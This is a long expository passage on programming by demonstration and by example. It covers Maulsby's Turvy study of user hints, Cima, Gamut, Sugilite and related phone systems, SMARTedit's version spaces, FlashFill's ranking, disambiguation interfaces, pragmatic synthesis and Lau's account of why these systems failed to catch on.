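| Kurt van Lehn: | Lehn | "the last two words" | The same, including the word "van" if it comes before the surname |

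Kate's hints describe the entry in front of her rather than a rule for the whole list. "The very first word" is right for Michalski but would select "D." in the entry by Angluin and Smith. "The last two words" is right for van Lehn but would select "E. Agre" in another entry. A spoken hint can therefore be as specific as a demonstration, and Turvy still has to generalize from it.

Speech also did not prevent a mistake with the date. Kate said that she was adding the last two digits of the date, but she typed "88" instead of copying it from the end of the entry. Turvy took 88 for a constant and offered to type it in the next heading too. Kate had to select the right digits before Turvy could form the pattern "two digits before the period at the end of the paragraph".

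The exchange about van Lehn shows how hard it can be to name the feature that matters. When Turvy asked Kate why she had selected two words, she correctly replied that they made up his last name, but Turvy had no knowledge of names and couldn't use the answer. Turvy then highlighted "van" and asked whether it should look for that exact word, and Kate hesitantly agreed. This rule would miss a surname that begins with "de". The researcher had deliberately made Turvy propose "van" instead of "any lowercase word" to see how people would respond.

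Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) print another version of this conversation, combining two participants into one called Pam. In this version, Turvy asks whether it should look for a lowercase word, and Pam gives the same hesitant answer. The user accepts Turvy's proposal in both versions, but only the lowercase-word proposal is likely to work on other names.

### Which hints people gave

Four people took part in a pilot study. According to Maulsby, the main experiment had eight participants: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. *Teaching Agents to Learn* (Maulsby and Witten, 1997) gives the number as seven. Participants knew that a person was playing Turvy, but nobody told them which commands or words it would understand. The task instructions also avoided mentioning the features Turvy needed to learn.

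All the participants arrived at much the same commands for controlling Turvy, such as "do the next one", "do the rest" and "stop". They were less forthcoming about what Turvy should pay attention to:

| Hint | How people used it |
|---|---|
| "Look for" a feature, such as a colon before italics | Without difficulty |
| "Look here, this is important" | Only when Turvy prompted them |
| "I did this because" of some feature | Only when Turvy prompted them |
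| "I'm repeating what I did before" | One person |
| "This is similar to" an earlier example | Nobody |
| "This case is different" | Nobody |

Maulsby had expected people to point at text that would help Turvy recognize the right item, because pointing avoids having to name it. Only two people did, pointing at notes under the entries that identified each one as a paper or a book. Otherwise, people selected only the text they wanted to edit. In the pilot, Turvy pointed at the colon after a surname and asked whether it was important, but people thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake.

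Open questions didn't work well either. The question "What's different about this case?" confused people, and when asked to point at something in the text, they hesitated if the difference was in the formatting. Proposing a guess worked best. People almost always replied with the correct feature, even when Turvy hadn't mentioned it and they had no list to choose from. A guess shows the user what kind of answer the agent can use, so even a wrong one may help her find the right words.

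An agent therefore can't rely on people to identify the critical features without prompting, but it can get this information by asking in the right way. This is more encouraging than what happened with Peridot, where people tended to answer "yes" to everything. The difference may be because people could answer Turvy in their own words, whereas most of Peridot's questions called for a single letter. Kate's answer about "van" shows that people may still agree to a guess when they have no better idea.

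Participants also had to learn to describe names and titles by their punctuation and formatting. They learned by imitating Turvy, which described each pattern aloud when it first searched for it. Early in the pilot, Turvy did not do this, and people had little idea how to answer its questions. By the end of the main experiment, participants used Turvy's terms more than bibliographic ones, and often combined the two in one instruction. Maulsby cautions that there were too few participants to draw statistical conclusions.

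### What the simulation can't show

Lieberman and Maulsby report that Turvy did nearly all the editing for 14 of the 18 entries in the headings task; the other four served as examples. It made four mistakes on average. Doing the task by hand would have taken more than 110 mouse clicks, 70 key presses and 90 menu commands, so Turvy looks worthwhile even counting the conversation needed to teach it.

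In Maulsby's account of the main experiment, five participants were talkative and three were quiet. The quiet ones, all programmers, started working without describing the task and tended to tell Turvy to skip a difficult entry instead of explaining it. Most participants said they would have spoken less if Turvy had been in another room, since they trusted it to understand speech only because they knew it was human. One person in the pilot refused to use Turvy at all, believing that a user would have to foresee every special case, as in ordinary programming.

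The researcher may also have understood more than a program would, which Maulsby names as the main risk of the method. The published accounts give some reason to worry, because Maulsby's chapter describes Turvy as spotting keywords without parsing sentences, but he and Witten later wrote that Turvy did parse them.

### Cima turns the hints into rules

Maulsby and Witten built Cima after the experiment to test how much a machine can do with such hints. The program learns patterns in text from examples, predictions the user rejects, and hints, which she either types or gives by selecting text and choosing "look here" from a menu.

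Cima builds a rule by adding one feature at a time until the rule excludes every negative example. It then keeps adding features until the rule specifies where the selected text starts and ends, since a text editor can't select a surname using a rule that merely recognizes one. When several features would work, Cima gives priority to those that the user has suggested, that other rules already use, or that its built-in knowledge marks as important. If no single rule covers all the positive examples, it adds another rule for the remaining ones.

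Maulsby and Witten's example is a user who wants to click on any phone number in a list of addresses and have the computer dial it. She lives in area code 617, so the program should select "243-6166" without the code when it is local, but "(403) 255-6191" with the code when it is not. She teaches Cima with some local numbers first. The table compares how it learns the rule for local numbers with and without hints:

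| What the user provides | First rule | Rule that excludes 255-6191 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | The text "243-6166" | Three digits, a hyphen and four digits, after "617) " |
| Examples, and pointing at "(617)" | The text "243-6166" after "(617) " | Three digits, a hyphen and four digits, after "(617) " |
| An example, and the hints "It follows my area code" and "any numbers" | A number, a hyphen and a number, after ") " | A number, a hyphen and a number, after "617) " |

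Given only examples, Cima first looks at the number itself. After two examples it has learned the pattern of digits, but this pattern also fits the last part of Cheri's number, (403) 255-6191, so Cima wrongly selects "255-6191" and the user corrects it. No pattern within the selected text covers all four correct selections and excludes the wrong one, so Cima can only list the four numbers separately. It treats such a list as a sign that it is using the wrong features, so it starts looking at the neighbouring text and finds "617) ".

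Pointing at "(617)" directs Cima to the neighbouring text from the start, so after two examples it has a rule that excludes Cheri's number. The typed hint is less precise. Cima has no concept of an area code, but the word "follows" makes it look at the text before the number, and the examples determine what it looks for there. Its built-in knowledge gives importance to brackets, so it chooses the closing bracket. This bracket comes before Cheri's number too, so Cima needs her number as a negative example before it adds "617".

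Pointing works best here, although Turvy's participants hardly ever gave this kind of hint. An agent would probably have to prompt for it, or propose the area code itself.

Even with enough examples, Cima can learn a rule that is right by coincidence. One local number in the list, "339-8184", has no area code and comes after a semicolon. Cima makes the semicolon part of a new rule. If someone's only number were local and had no area code, it would directly follow a name, and no rule would select it.

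Maulsby and Witten tested Cima on the bibliography tasks, using recordings of what participants had said and done. Its predictions were 95% as accurate as Turvy's. This suggests that the researcher had not made Turvy much better at learning than a program could be, at least for these text patterns. The test did not evaluate the conversation, because the participants had been answering a human's questions and someone still had to transcribe their speech for Cima.

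### Gamut: hints about things that are not on the screen

Pointing may be more useful in drawings, where relations are harder to put into words. Lieberman and Maulsby describe how the drawing system Mondrian learns to take apart a circuit board from video images. A technician labels parts of the picture, such as "ribbon cable", and then demonstrates the steps. Mondrian can repeat them on another picture by finding the parts with matching labels. It also accepts spoken advice about how to generalize.

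Gamut, Richard McDaniel and Brad Myers's system for building video games, uses hints for information that isn't normally visible. In *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, McDaniel points out that a chess bishop's appearance doesn't show that it can move only diagonally. A player also has to remember whose turn it is. Users may not realize that a behaviour depends on such facts, or may think them too obvious to mention.

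In Gamut, the user draws objects to represent facts about the game, such as whose turn it is. She can put a turn marker in the margin outside the window that players will see. To show a spaceship's speed and direction, she attaches an arrow to it. She then demonstrates the movement by dragging the ship and its arrow to where the arrow ended, and highlights the arrow's original position to tell Gamut that it matters.

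Highlighting narrows the search for a rule. Suppose the game contains 12 objects, each with nine points that a position could depend on, such as its corners and centre. If the ship's new position depends on one of these points, there are 12 × 9 = 108 possibilities. If it depends on one point from each of two objects, there are 66 pairs of objects and 81 combinations of points for each pair, which makes 5,346 possibilities. Highlighting the right objects reduces these numbers to 9 and 81.

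Gamut then has to work out from the demonstration which of the remaining relations the user meant. The ship moved to the arrow's tip, not its middle, which rules out most of the nine. But if the arrow is 40 pixels long, the rule could still be "move to the tip" or "move 40 pixels in the direction of the arrow". A second demonstration with a longer arrow would distinguish the two. The user can also mark a behaviour as wrong when she tests the game, and Gamut revises the program as soon as she gives a new example.

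McDaniel considers listing possible rules and letting the user choose. He thinks this works if a short phrase can describe each rule, but not if the choice concerns a small part of a complicated expression. Highlighting spares the user from reading such expressions, but she still has to know what the behaviour depends on. McDaniel accepts that Gamut won't work out a behaviour she doesn't understand herself. Turvy's participants knew which text they wanted but rarely pointed at the context that identified it, so Gamut's users may also need to learn when a highlight would help.

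### Sugilite, Appinite and Pumice: giving the reason in speech

Between 2017 and 2019, Toby Li, Brad Myers and colleagues combined speech and demonstration on phones in three systems: Sugilite, Appinite and Pumice. A Sugilite user might say "order a cappuccino". If Sugilite has no procedure for this, she demonstrates the task once in the coffee shop's app. The word "cappuccino" appears both in her command and on the item she taps, so Sugilite can treat the drink as a variable and use other menu items as alternatives.

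The command can't explain a choice that it doesn't mention. Suppose the user says "order a pizza" on Monday and taps a restaurant called Bella. Bella is first in the list, and it also offers the quickest delivery and the lowest fee. By Friday, the order of the list, the delivery times and the fees have changed:

| Data description | Restaurant it selects on Monday | Restaurant it selects on Friday |
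|---|---|---|
| The restaurant named Bella | Bella | Bella |
| The first in the list | Bella | Roma |
| The quickest delivery | Bella | Napoli |
| The lowest fee | Bella | Verde |

The recording from Monday fits all four descriptions. Appinite has the user explain her choice in words and turns the explanation into a data description, which might save her several more demonstrations. If she says "because it gets here soonest", only the third description remains, and the program will order from Napoli on Friday.

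Her reason still doesn't cover every case. She might not want the quickest delivery if it cost five times as much, but the fee was low on Monday, so she had no need to mention price. A vaguer reason, such as "because it's quick", leaves more open, since it could mean the quickest restaurant or any that delivers within half an hour.

When an instruction is vague, Pumice asks the user to explain it. If a user says "if it's hot, order an iced coffee", Pumice can ask how to tell whether it is hot. The user can reply with a spoken temperature, then demonstrate where to find the current one in a weather app so that the program can read it and check the condition.

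The evidence for these systems is limited and predates today's language models. The laboratory study of Pumice, for example, had ten participants, which is enough to find out whether people can teach this way but too few to estimate how often the resulting program does what they meant in new situations.

### When people show and when they speak

More recent work also lets users answer a question with a demonstration. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026), which cites Pumice as a precedent, describes a system for creating moving objects in a 3D scene. A user can say "put a door on this gate, opening like this", point at the gate and trace an arc with her hand. A language model interprets her words together with a summary of the movement, and the system then estimates where the hinge is, how far the door opens and how fast. It shows a preview, which she can correct with words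 or another movement. If the request is unclear, the system can ask her to show how the door should open.

Twelve people used three versions of the system to reproduce movements they saw in the scene. They said they had finished 89% of the trials with the full system and 47% with speech alone. Nine of the twelve preferred the full system. But the study did not establish that the full system made their results more accurate, so the higher completion rate may partly reflect how satisfied people were with what they had made. The study also could not isolate the contribution of the demonstrated movements, because the full system also added pointing and a two-handed gesture for size. People pointed in about 80% of their turns and demonstrated a movement in 21%.

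This is much more pointing than Maulsby observed, but it served a different purpose. People pointed to show which object they wanted to change. Turvy's participants readily selected text for that reason too, but they rarely pointed at something else to explain their choice. After the full system asked a question, 93% of later turns in the same trial included hand input, which fits Maulsby's finding that people give more information when an agent prompts them.

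People may also prefer not to describe a change when they can make it directly. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people, mostly data journalists, a tool for programming interactive maps with buttons and sliders or by typing requests to a language model. Participants made only 6.14% of their edits with language, mainly to automate repetitive changes or when they didn't know which control to use. The controls reminded them of what was possible, whereas they had to think of a description before making a request.

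These were edits to a finished product, not recordings for a program to generalize, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would explain a demonstration. It does suggest that people may not volunteer explanations even when the system can understand them.

### What narration leaves out

With narration, users explain a procedure while they demonstrate it, and some commercial agents now record narration along with the screen. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) studied narrated demonstrations of the football tactics mentioned at the beginning, where a model's first programs were about 70% correct. Twenty experienced players each recorded two demonstrations while wearing headsets that showed virtual teammates and opponents.

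Ten of the players got programs that scored above 80% for correct behaviour or for including the right decisions. Nine of them had stated the purpose of their actions, and seven had said what to do if the play went differently, such as passing when a shot wasn't possible. Among the other ten players, three had not explained their reasons and four had not considered other outcomes. This supports the idea that reasons and alternatives are the most useful things to put into words, but doesn't prove it, because good explainers may also have given clearer demonstrations, and nobody taught without narration for comparison.

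To draw an opponent away from the goal, one player moved to the side of the field while staying near the teammate with the ball, and said, "to lure the opponent to the side of the field, move around here." The model learned only to move to the side, so its program could choose a position near the goal, far from the teammate. The player had shown that they were staying near the teammate but had not said so, and the model did not infer this condition from the movement.

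Players could then correct the program by talking and pointing, usually once. In the cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the share of players' intended decisions that the program included rose by about 17 percentage points on average. The program's behaviour also improved by about 7 points, but this could have been chance. Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure. One ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as an instruction and cut the program short.

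Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system takes narration at face value and can't detect when an instruction is ambiguous or incomplete. They suggest that future agents could look for missing details before writing the program. Maulsby's results indicate that such an agent should ask specific questions, since "Should I stay close to my teammate?" would probably get a more useful answer than "Is anything else important?"

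## SMARTedit and FlashFill: keeping every program that fits

A system can ask the user a specific question only if it has a record of which interpretations are still possible. Most of the earlier systems don't keep one. Eager, for example, tries features in a fixed order and stops at the first one that has a pattern. SMARTedit, a text editor from the University of Washington, keeps every program in its language that fits the demonstrations. Each new demonstration removes the programs that conflict with it.

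This set of programs is the version space. Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in 1982 for learning concepts, where the answer for each example is yes or no. An editing command has a more complicated result, because it turns one state of the document into another. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2003), in *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra*, therefore extended version spaces to functions with any kind of output. If H is the set of functions that the language can express, the version space V is:

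V = {h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every example (i, o)}

In SMARTedit, i is the state before an action and o is the state after it. A state consists of the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and the selection.

### Five readings of one cursor movement

Suppose a user is editing a list of greetings. In "Dear Ann" she moves the cursor to column 5, counting from 0, which puts it just before the name. In "To: Dear Bob" she moves it to column 9, again just before the name. The table shows where five possible readings of the first movement would put the cursor on each line:

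| Reading | "Dear Ann" | "To: Dear Bob" | "Dear Mary Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After "Dear " | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| After the first space | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Before "Ann" | 5 | no match | 10 |
| After the last space | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| What the user did | 5 | 9 | not yet shown |

All five readings fit the first demonstration, but only "after 'Dear '" and "after the last space" also fit the second. More lines like "Dear Tom" would never separate these two, because both give the same column on every such line. On "Dear Mary Ann", one gives column 5 and the other column 10, so this is the line to ask about.

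If the system doesn't ask the user which program they meant, it needs another way to choose. Lau and colleagues give each program a prior weight, the probability the designer assigns to it before any demonstration. When a demonstration rules out some programs, SMARTedit rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The probability of a result is the total weight of the programs that produce it.

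Suppose the designer gives "after 'Dear '" a weight of 0.4, "after the first space" and "before 'Ann'" 0.2 each, and the other two readings 0.1 each. After the first demonstration, three readings predict column 5 for "Dear Mary Ann", with a total weight of 0.7. After the second, only the readings weighted 0.4 and 0.1 remain. Their weights rescale to 80% and 20%, so the system would move the cursor to column 5. If the designer had swapped these two weights, the same demonstrations would have led to column 10.

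The weights are a preference-ordering bias, like Eager's list, and they can be just as wrong. But the system keeps the less likely reading and can detect that it conflicts with the more likely one. Lau and colleagues set the weights mostly by their own judgement. More recent work uses language models to set them.

### Building a large space from small ones

A program with several steps has far too many readings to list. Lau and colleagues deal with this by combining small version spaces into larger ones, a method they call version space algebra. It has three operations:

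- A union contains the programs from either of two spaces. SMARTedit's space of cursor positions is a union of row and column positions, distances in characters or words, and searches for text.
- A join pairs each program in one space with each program in another. A row and a column make a position, and a sequence of actions makes a complete program.
- A transform converts the inputs and outputs of a space so that another space can use it. For example, it turns a general function that adds a constant to a number into "two rows down".

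A join saves a lot of storage if its parts are independent, meaning any reading of one can go with any reading of another. For example, a system could store the 24 procedures for archiving a file as 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 readings and combine them only when it needs to. A program of ten steps with five readings each would have 5¹⁰ versions, almost ten million, but the system would store only 50 readings.

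Some steps depend on earlier ones. For instance, a program can't paste text before it has cut or copied any. The designer can still treat the steps as independent, which is much faster but may leave some impossible programs in the space.

SMARTedit can also store some spaces without listing their members. Suppose the user moves the cursor to just before "Ann Lee". She might have been searching for "A", "An", "Ann" or any longer string starting there. If she next moves to just before "Anna Bell", the longest possibility is "Ann", the part the two names share. If she passed the word "At" on the way, "A" is no longer possible, because a search for "A" would have stopped there. SMARTedit needs to store only the shortest and longest remaining strings, "An" and "Ann".

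SMARTedit still needs a feature bias, because a larger space of programs usually takes more demonstrations to narrow down. *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes choosing the language carefully so that it contains programs people might want and leaves out nonsensical ones.

### Deleting comments from a web page

To teach SMARTedit, the user presses a button, does the task once and presses the button again. She can then step through the program on the next case. At each step SMARTedit shows its most likely result, and she either continues or asks for another guess.

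Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to delete the comments in a web page, which all begin with `<!--`. She moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. The word "sample" comes just before this comment, so she might have been searching for "sample", "ample" or `<!--`, or moving forward 42 characters.

SMARTedit's first guess for the next comment, to which it assigns a probability of 36%, is wrong. It searches for "ample" and so moves the cursor to the end of the word "example". This guess ranks first because SMARTedit's designers gave the greatest prior weight to search strings of five characters, and `<!--` has only four. The second guess, at 26%, is correct. When the user accepts it, that counts as another demonstration and rules out "sample" and "ample". SMARTedit then finds the third comment, assigning that guess a probability of 93%.

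SMARTedit learns from the states before and after an action, not from individual keystrokes. If the user moves the cursor too far and comes back, or mistypes a word and corrects it, the result is the same as if she had done it right the first time. SMARTedit is therefore somewhat tolerant of the mistakes that caused trouble for earlier systems.

SMARTedit still has to identify where each repetition starts. In the basic version, the user marks the beginning and end. Lau and colleagues also tried having the user mark only the start of the task. SMARTedit then kept separate spaces for loops of one step, two steps and so on. In a third version, the recorder was always on, as in Eager. The system had to treat every action as a possible starting point, and the number of spaces grew with the cube of the number of actions. They found this version less useful, mainly because the space kept growing.

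### How many demonstrations SMARTedit needed

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks. They counted how many repetitions it needed before its program handled all the remaining ones correctly:

| Demonstrations needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

These are good results, since 18 of the 30 tasks needed at most two demonstrations. But one of the system's designers gave the demonstrations, and other people might have taught it less consistently. Nine tasks needed only one demonstration, though in one of them someone also had to tell SMARTedit when to leave an inner loop.

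The task that needed 19 demonstrations, converting a long array of numbers to another format, shows why it matters which cases the user demonstrates. After two demonstrations, SMARTedit had a program that worked for the third through eighteenth cases. The nineteenth crossed from one row of the array to the next. Two interpretations that had always agreed gave different results there, and SMARTedit chose the wrong one. If the user had demonstrated this case earlier, three demonstrations would have been enough.

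In one study, six computer science undergraduates did seven tasks with SMARTedit and then repeated them by hand, so the manual method had the benefit of practice. SMARTedit saved them time on tasks with more than about 15 repetitions. For two of its designers, who tried one of the tasks, the threshold was five.

The students had difficulty with loops inside loops. Only one completed the inner-loop task as intended, and another avoided the inner loop by making two passes. The others assumed that SMARTedit would learn when to leave the inner loop, but they had to tell it each time.

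Users also complained that they couldn't undo several steps. If a user accepted a wrong guess by moving on, SMARTedit treated the guess as a demonstration and could rule out the correct program. Sometimes no program was left, and the user had to start again. Lau and colleagues point out that users could recover from such mistakes if a system assigned a small probability to programs that conflict with an example instead of removing them.

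### FlashFill ranks programs for a spreadsheet

FlashFill applies a similar method to spreadsheets. The user types the result she wants for one or two rows, and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column. It never records her steps, so this is programming by example in the narrower sense. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the prototype, an Excel add-in called QuickCode.

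Gulwani studied online forums where people asked for help with spreadsheets. In one case, a user wanted to extract telephone numbers from untidy lines of text. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after a closing bracket, but some lines had no bracket. He then suggested taking the characters around the first hyphen, but one line had a hyphen in a name. His third program looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, which worked for the whole spreadsheet.

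A program that accepted only digits in those places would have given the same results. A program that required the first three to be 865, the area code in all the user's examples, might have done so too. Gulwani concludes that a system only has to narrow the choice to programs that give the same results on the user's existing rows, rather than identify a single program. This makes the problem easier, although the remaining programs may give different results when she adds new rows.

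FlashFill's language can copy part of a cell, insert fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step and choose between cases. It describes the start and end of a copied piece either by counting characters or by the pattern of text on each side. It stores the possible programs compactly, much as SMARTedit does, and ranks them by simplicity. Suppose the user types "Ann" next to "Dear Ann". These are some of the programs that fit:

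| Program | Result for "Dear Mary Ann" | How it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Ann" every time | Ann | Low, because copied text ranks above fixed text |
| Copy everything from column 5 | Mary Ann | Low, because patterns ranks above counted positions |
| Copy everything after the first space | Mary Ann | High |
| Copy everything after the last space | Ann | High |

Gulwani's rules also rank programs higher if they join fewer pieces or use broader types of character. He calls some of these choices subjective but reports that they work well. As he describes them, the rules leave some cases open, such as whether to prefer the first space or the last.

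The prototype therefore compares the remaining programs' results for each row. If they are all the same, it fills in the cell. If they differ, it fills in the result from the highest-ranked program and highlights the cell. The user can right-click it to see the other results or type her own. With the examples in the table, it would highlight the cell next to "Dear Mary Ann".

The prototype can also detect some mistakes in the examples. In one test, a user wrote "Otis, D." for Otis Daniels, "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones and "Mary, L." for Mary Leslie. No simple rule explained the extra "e", so the system set that example aside, learned from the other two and asked whether she had meant "Kimberly, J." Given the same three examples, SMARTedit might have ended up with no programs.

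According to Gulwani, the prototype usually needed one to four rounds of examples and took less than a tenth of a second per round. Later work replaced hand-written rankings with ones learned from data. Microsoft's patent *Ranking for inductive synthesis of string transformations* describes a method that uses tasks with many examples to learn how likely each kind of expression is to belong to the right program. The method can then choose a program for a new task given only a few examples. *A Machine Learning Framework for Programming by Example* (Menon, Tamuz and colleagues, 2013) also uses machine learning to speed up the search itself, which allows a less restricted language than version space algebra requires.

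### Choosing what to ask

An input such as "Dear Mary Ann" is a distinguishing input if two programs that fit the examples give different results for it. Some earlier systems for writing programs automatically picked two such programs and invented a distinguishing input. Gulwani argues that this wouldn't work well for spreadsheets, because it could bother the user with differences that never occur in her data. Looking for distinguishing inputs among her own rows avoids this problem.

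When several rows could separate the programs, some are more useful than others. Suppose the user has demonstrated only "Dear Ann", and the five readings from the cursor example are equally likely. Asking about "Dear Mary Ann" would leave either three readings or two, with an average of:

3/5 × 3 + 2/5 × 2 = 2.6

Asking about "To: Dear Bob" would leave two readings if she answers column 9, and one otherwise:

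2/5 × 2 + 3/5 × 1 = 1.4

So "To: Dear Bob" is the better first question, and "Dear Mary Ann" becomes useful afterwards. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the most useful questions is computationally hard in general, and proposes a greedy method that picks the best next question without planning the whole series.

A system could instead show the user the programs and let her pick one. Blackwell's chapter *SWYN* compares correcting a program the user can't see to repairing a closed clock by shaking it. His system displays the text pattern it has inferred and everything the pattern matches. He also planned to highlight borderline matches for the user to accept or reject, which is close to what Gulwani's prototype does.

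Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) compared the two approaches in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. They built an interface called FlashProg, which works with FlashFill and several related systems. In the study it ran FlashExtract, which extracts tables of data from text files.

One version of FlashProg's interface let people browse programs. There could be as many as 10³⁰, too many to read through, so FlashProg described the highest-ranked program in English and offered alternatives for each part. The descriptions were still hard to understand. A correct program for finding the authors in a bibliography took everything between the first space and the first full stop after a capitalized word, which Mayer and colleagues admit would not be obvious even to a programmer.

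Another version replaced parts of the best program with alternatives, found the first place where the results differed, and asked the user which result was right. In the bibliography, for instance, it asked whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Each answer became a new example.

Twenty-nine people completed the study, in which they extracted data from three files. Each person used a basic interface for one file, the browsing version for another and the question version for the third. Mayer and colleagues then checked places in the data where mistakes were likely:

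| | Browsing programs | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compared with the basic interface | fewer (p = 0.06) | fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Share of people who used the feature | 45% | 93% |
| Average rating for usefulness, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Neither version made people noticeably slower. The evidence for asking questions is fairly strong, but the result for browsing narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Fewer than half the participants opened the list of programs, so the improvement with browsing may have had another cause. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with the browsing version may have spent longer looking at the screen. They found no significant difference in errors between the two versions, so although people preferred questions, the study doesn't show that questions work better.

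More than 50 other people started the study but didn't finish, so those who stayed may have been more patient than most users. Participants were more confident in their results after answering questions, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. They were not significantly more willing to trust the program with new files, which makes sense because the questions had covered only the file in front of them.

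These results agree with Maulsby's experience with Turvy, where people responded to concrete proposals more easily than to open questions. The researcher playing Turvy had to judge what was unclear, but FlashProg finds its questions by comparing programs, so each answer will rule some of them out.

Language models can now generate such questions without a version space. *Dango* (Chen, Case and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cleaning up tables in which a model reads the user's demonstrations and asks multiple-choice questions about anything that seems unclear. In a study of 38 people, participants finished tasks 32% and 45% faster with Dango than in two comparison conditions. Dango can also handle requests that are hard to demonstrate, such as deleting rows in which more than a quarter of the values are missing. But it relies on the model to detect ambiguity, so it could miss an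 interpretation that a version space would have kept, or ask about a difference that doesn't affect the user's data.

### Assuming that the user chose a helpful example

A version space uses an example only as a test that programs pass or fail. Pragmatic synthesis also uses the user's choice of example as evidence of what she meant. It assumes that she is trying to help, and that if she had meant something else, she would probably have picked an example that made that clearer.

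The idea comes from the study of language. In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) trace it to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative, and to the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical version of his view. Pu and colleagues applied this framework to programs in 2020.

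The cursor example can show how it works. Suppose there are only three possible readings, and the user can demonstrate one movement on any of three lines:

| Demonstration | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| "Dear Ann", column 5 | column 5; after "Dear "; after the last space |
| "Dear Mary Ann", column 5 | column 5; after "Dear " |
| "Dear Mary Ann", column 10 | after the last space |
| "To: Dear Bob", column 9 | after "Dear "; after the last space |
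| "To: Dear Bob", column 5 | column 5 |

The user demonstrates on "To: Dear Bob" by moving the cursor to column 9. This fits both "after the last space" and "after 'Dear '", and an ordinary version space with equal weights doesn't favor either. But if she had meant "after the last space", she could have removed the ambiguity by demonstrating on "Dear Mary Ann" instead. If she had meant "after 'Dear '", no single demonstration would have been clear, so "To: Dear Bob" was as good a choice as any.

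The framework turns this reasoning into numbers in three steps:

1. A literal listener divides its belief equally among the readings that fit. For example, it gives "after the last space" a probability of 1/2 after the user's demonstration, 1/3 after "Dear Ann", and 1 after "Dear Mary Ann" with the cursor in column 10.
2. A helpful user chooses each demonstration in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to her meaning. If she means "after the last space", she chooses "To: Dear Bob" with a probability of (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3 + 1) = 3/11. If she means "after 'Dear '", the probability is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 3/8.
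3. The pragmatic listener compares these two probabilities. It gives "after 'Dear '" a probability of (3/8) ÷ (3/8 + 3/11), or about 58%, and "after the last space" about 42%.

Pu and colleagues tested the approach on programs that describe simple patterns on a grid. In their user study, people communicated patterns more effectively to a pragmatic system than to one that only checked whether programs fitted the examples. Comparing many programs and many possible examples is impractical in larger languages. Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same reasoning to select training examples for a neural network, which learned to write text patterns more accurately than one trained without this selection.

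The approach depends on the user choosing which example to give. Someone who demonstrates "To: Dear Bob" because it is the next line in her file has given no hint about the other lines, and the 58% would be unjustified. This demands more than the teaching conditions for Metamouse, since the user has to consider which readings her example would leave open. Gulwani, by contrast, assumes that people can't be expected to provide representative examples at first. Pragmatic reasoning therefore seems better suited to deliberate teaching than to recordings of ordinary work.

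İnan and colleagues apply related ideas to requests in words. They found that 57% of 155 chart requests from a standard set of programming problems were ambiguous, although the problems were supposed to be unambiguous. In simulated conversations, one language model was given the intended chart and another wrote the code. Dialogue strategies based on pragmatics led to more correct code. However, no people took part, and a model given the right answer may explain it more clearly than a person would.

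### Why people didn't adopt these systems

By 2008, Lau had worked on SMARTedit and two other systems for programming by demonstration. Sheepdog learned to fix computer settings from recordings of experts, and CoScripter recorded tasks on the web as scripts that people could read and share. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, observes that no such technology had achieved widespread use. She argues that accurate learning was not enough and gives five reasons, based on user studies and informal feedback:

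- The systems failed badly. One mistake in a demonstration could leave SMARTedit without any program, and CoScripter could report success after going wrong halfway through a script.
- They were hard to correct. Users of SMARTedit wanted to edit a step such as "set the font size to 12" directly, without giving more examples.
- People couldn't understand what the systems had learned. SMARTedit described making text bold as setting "CharWeight" to 1, and Sheepdog's procedures were not readable at all.
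- They expected to automate everything. Early versions of Sheepdog failed if an instant message appeared while a procedure was running.
- They often weren't worth the effort. SMARTedit was a separate editor, and people didn't want to switch to it for a short task.

FlashFill is a partial test of this account, because Microsoft included it in Excel 2013. Mayer and colleagues call it the first mass-market product for programming by example. It meets several of Lau's conditions. People already have their data in Excel, so they don't have to switch programs. They can correct a result by typing in the cell and fill in difficult rows themselves. This supports her view that effort and ease of correction matter.

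FlashFill's release is harder to reconcile with her argument that people need to understand the program, because its users see only the results. After expert users of a related data extraction tool complained that they couldn't see how it worked, Microsoft added an option to display the program. One of them replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." People may not need to read a program when they can check all its results in a column.

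Mistakes also do less damage in FlashFill. It treats each row separately, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. In a web script, one wrong step usually spoils everything after it. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step script would succeed only about 60% of the time. Errors in other systems can also be much more serious than a wrong name in a cell. Lau reports that system administrators worried that a Sheepdog procedure might erase a client's hard disk, and even 99% accuracy would not have reassured them.

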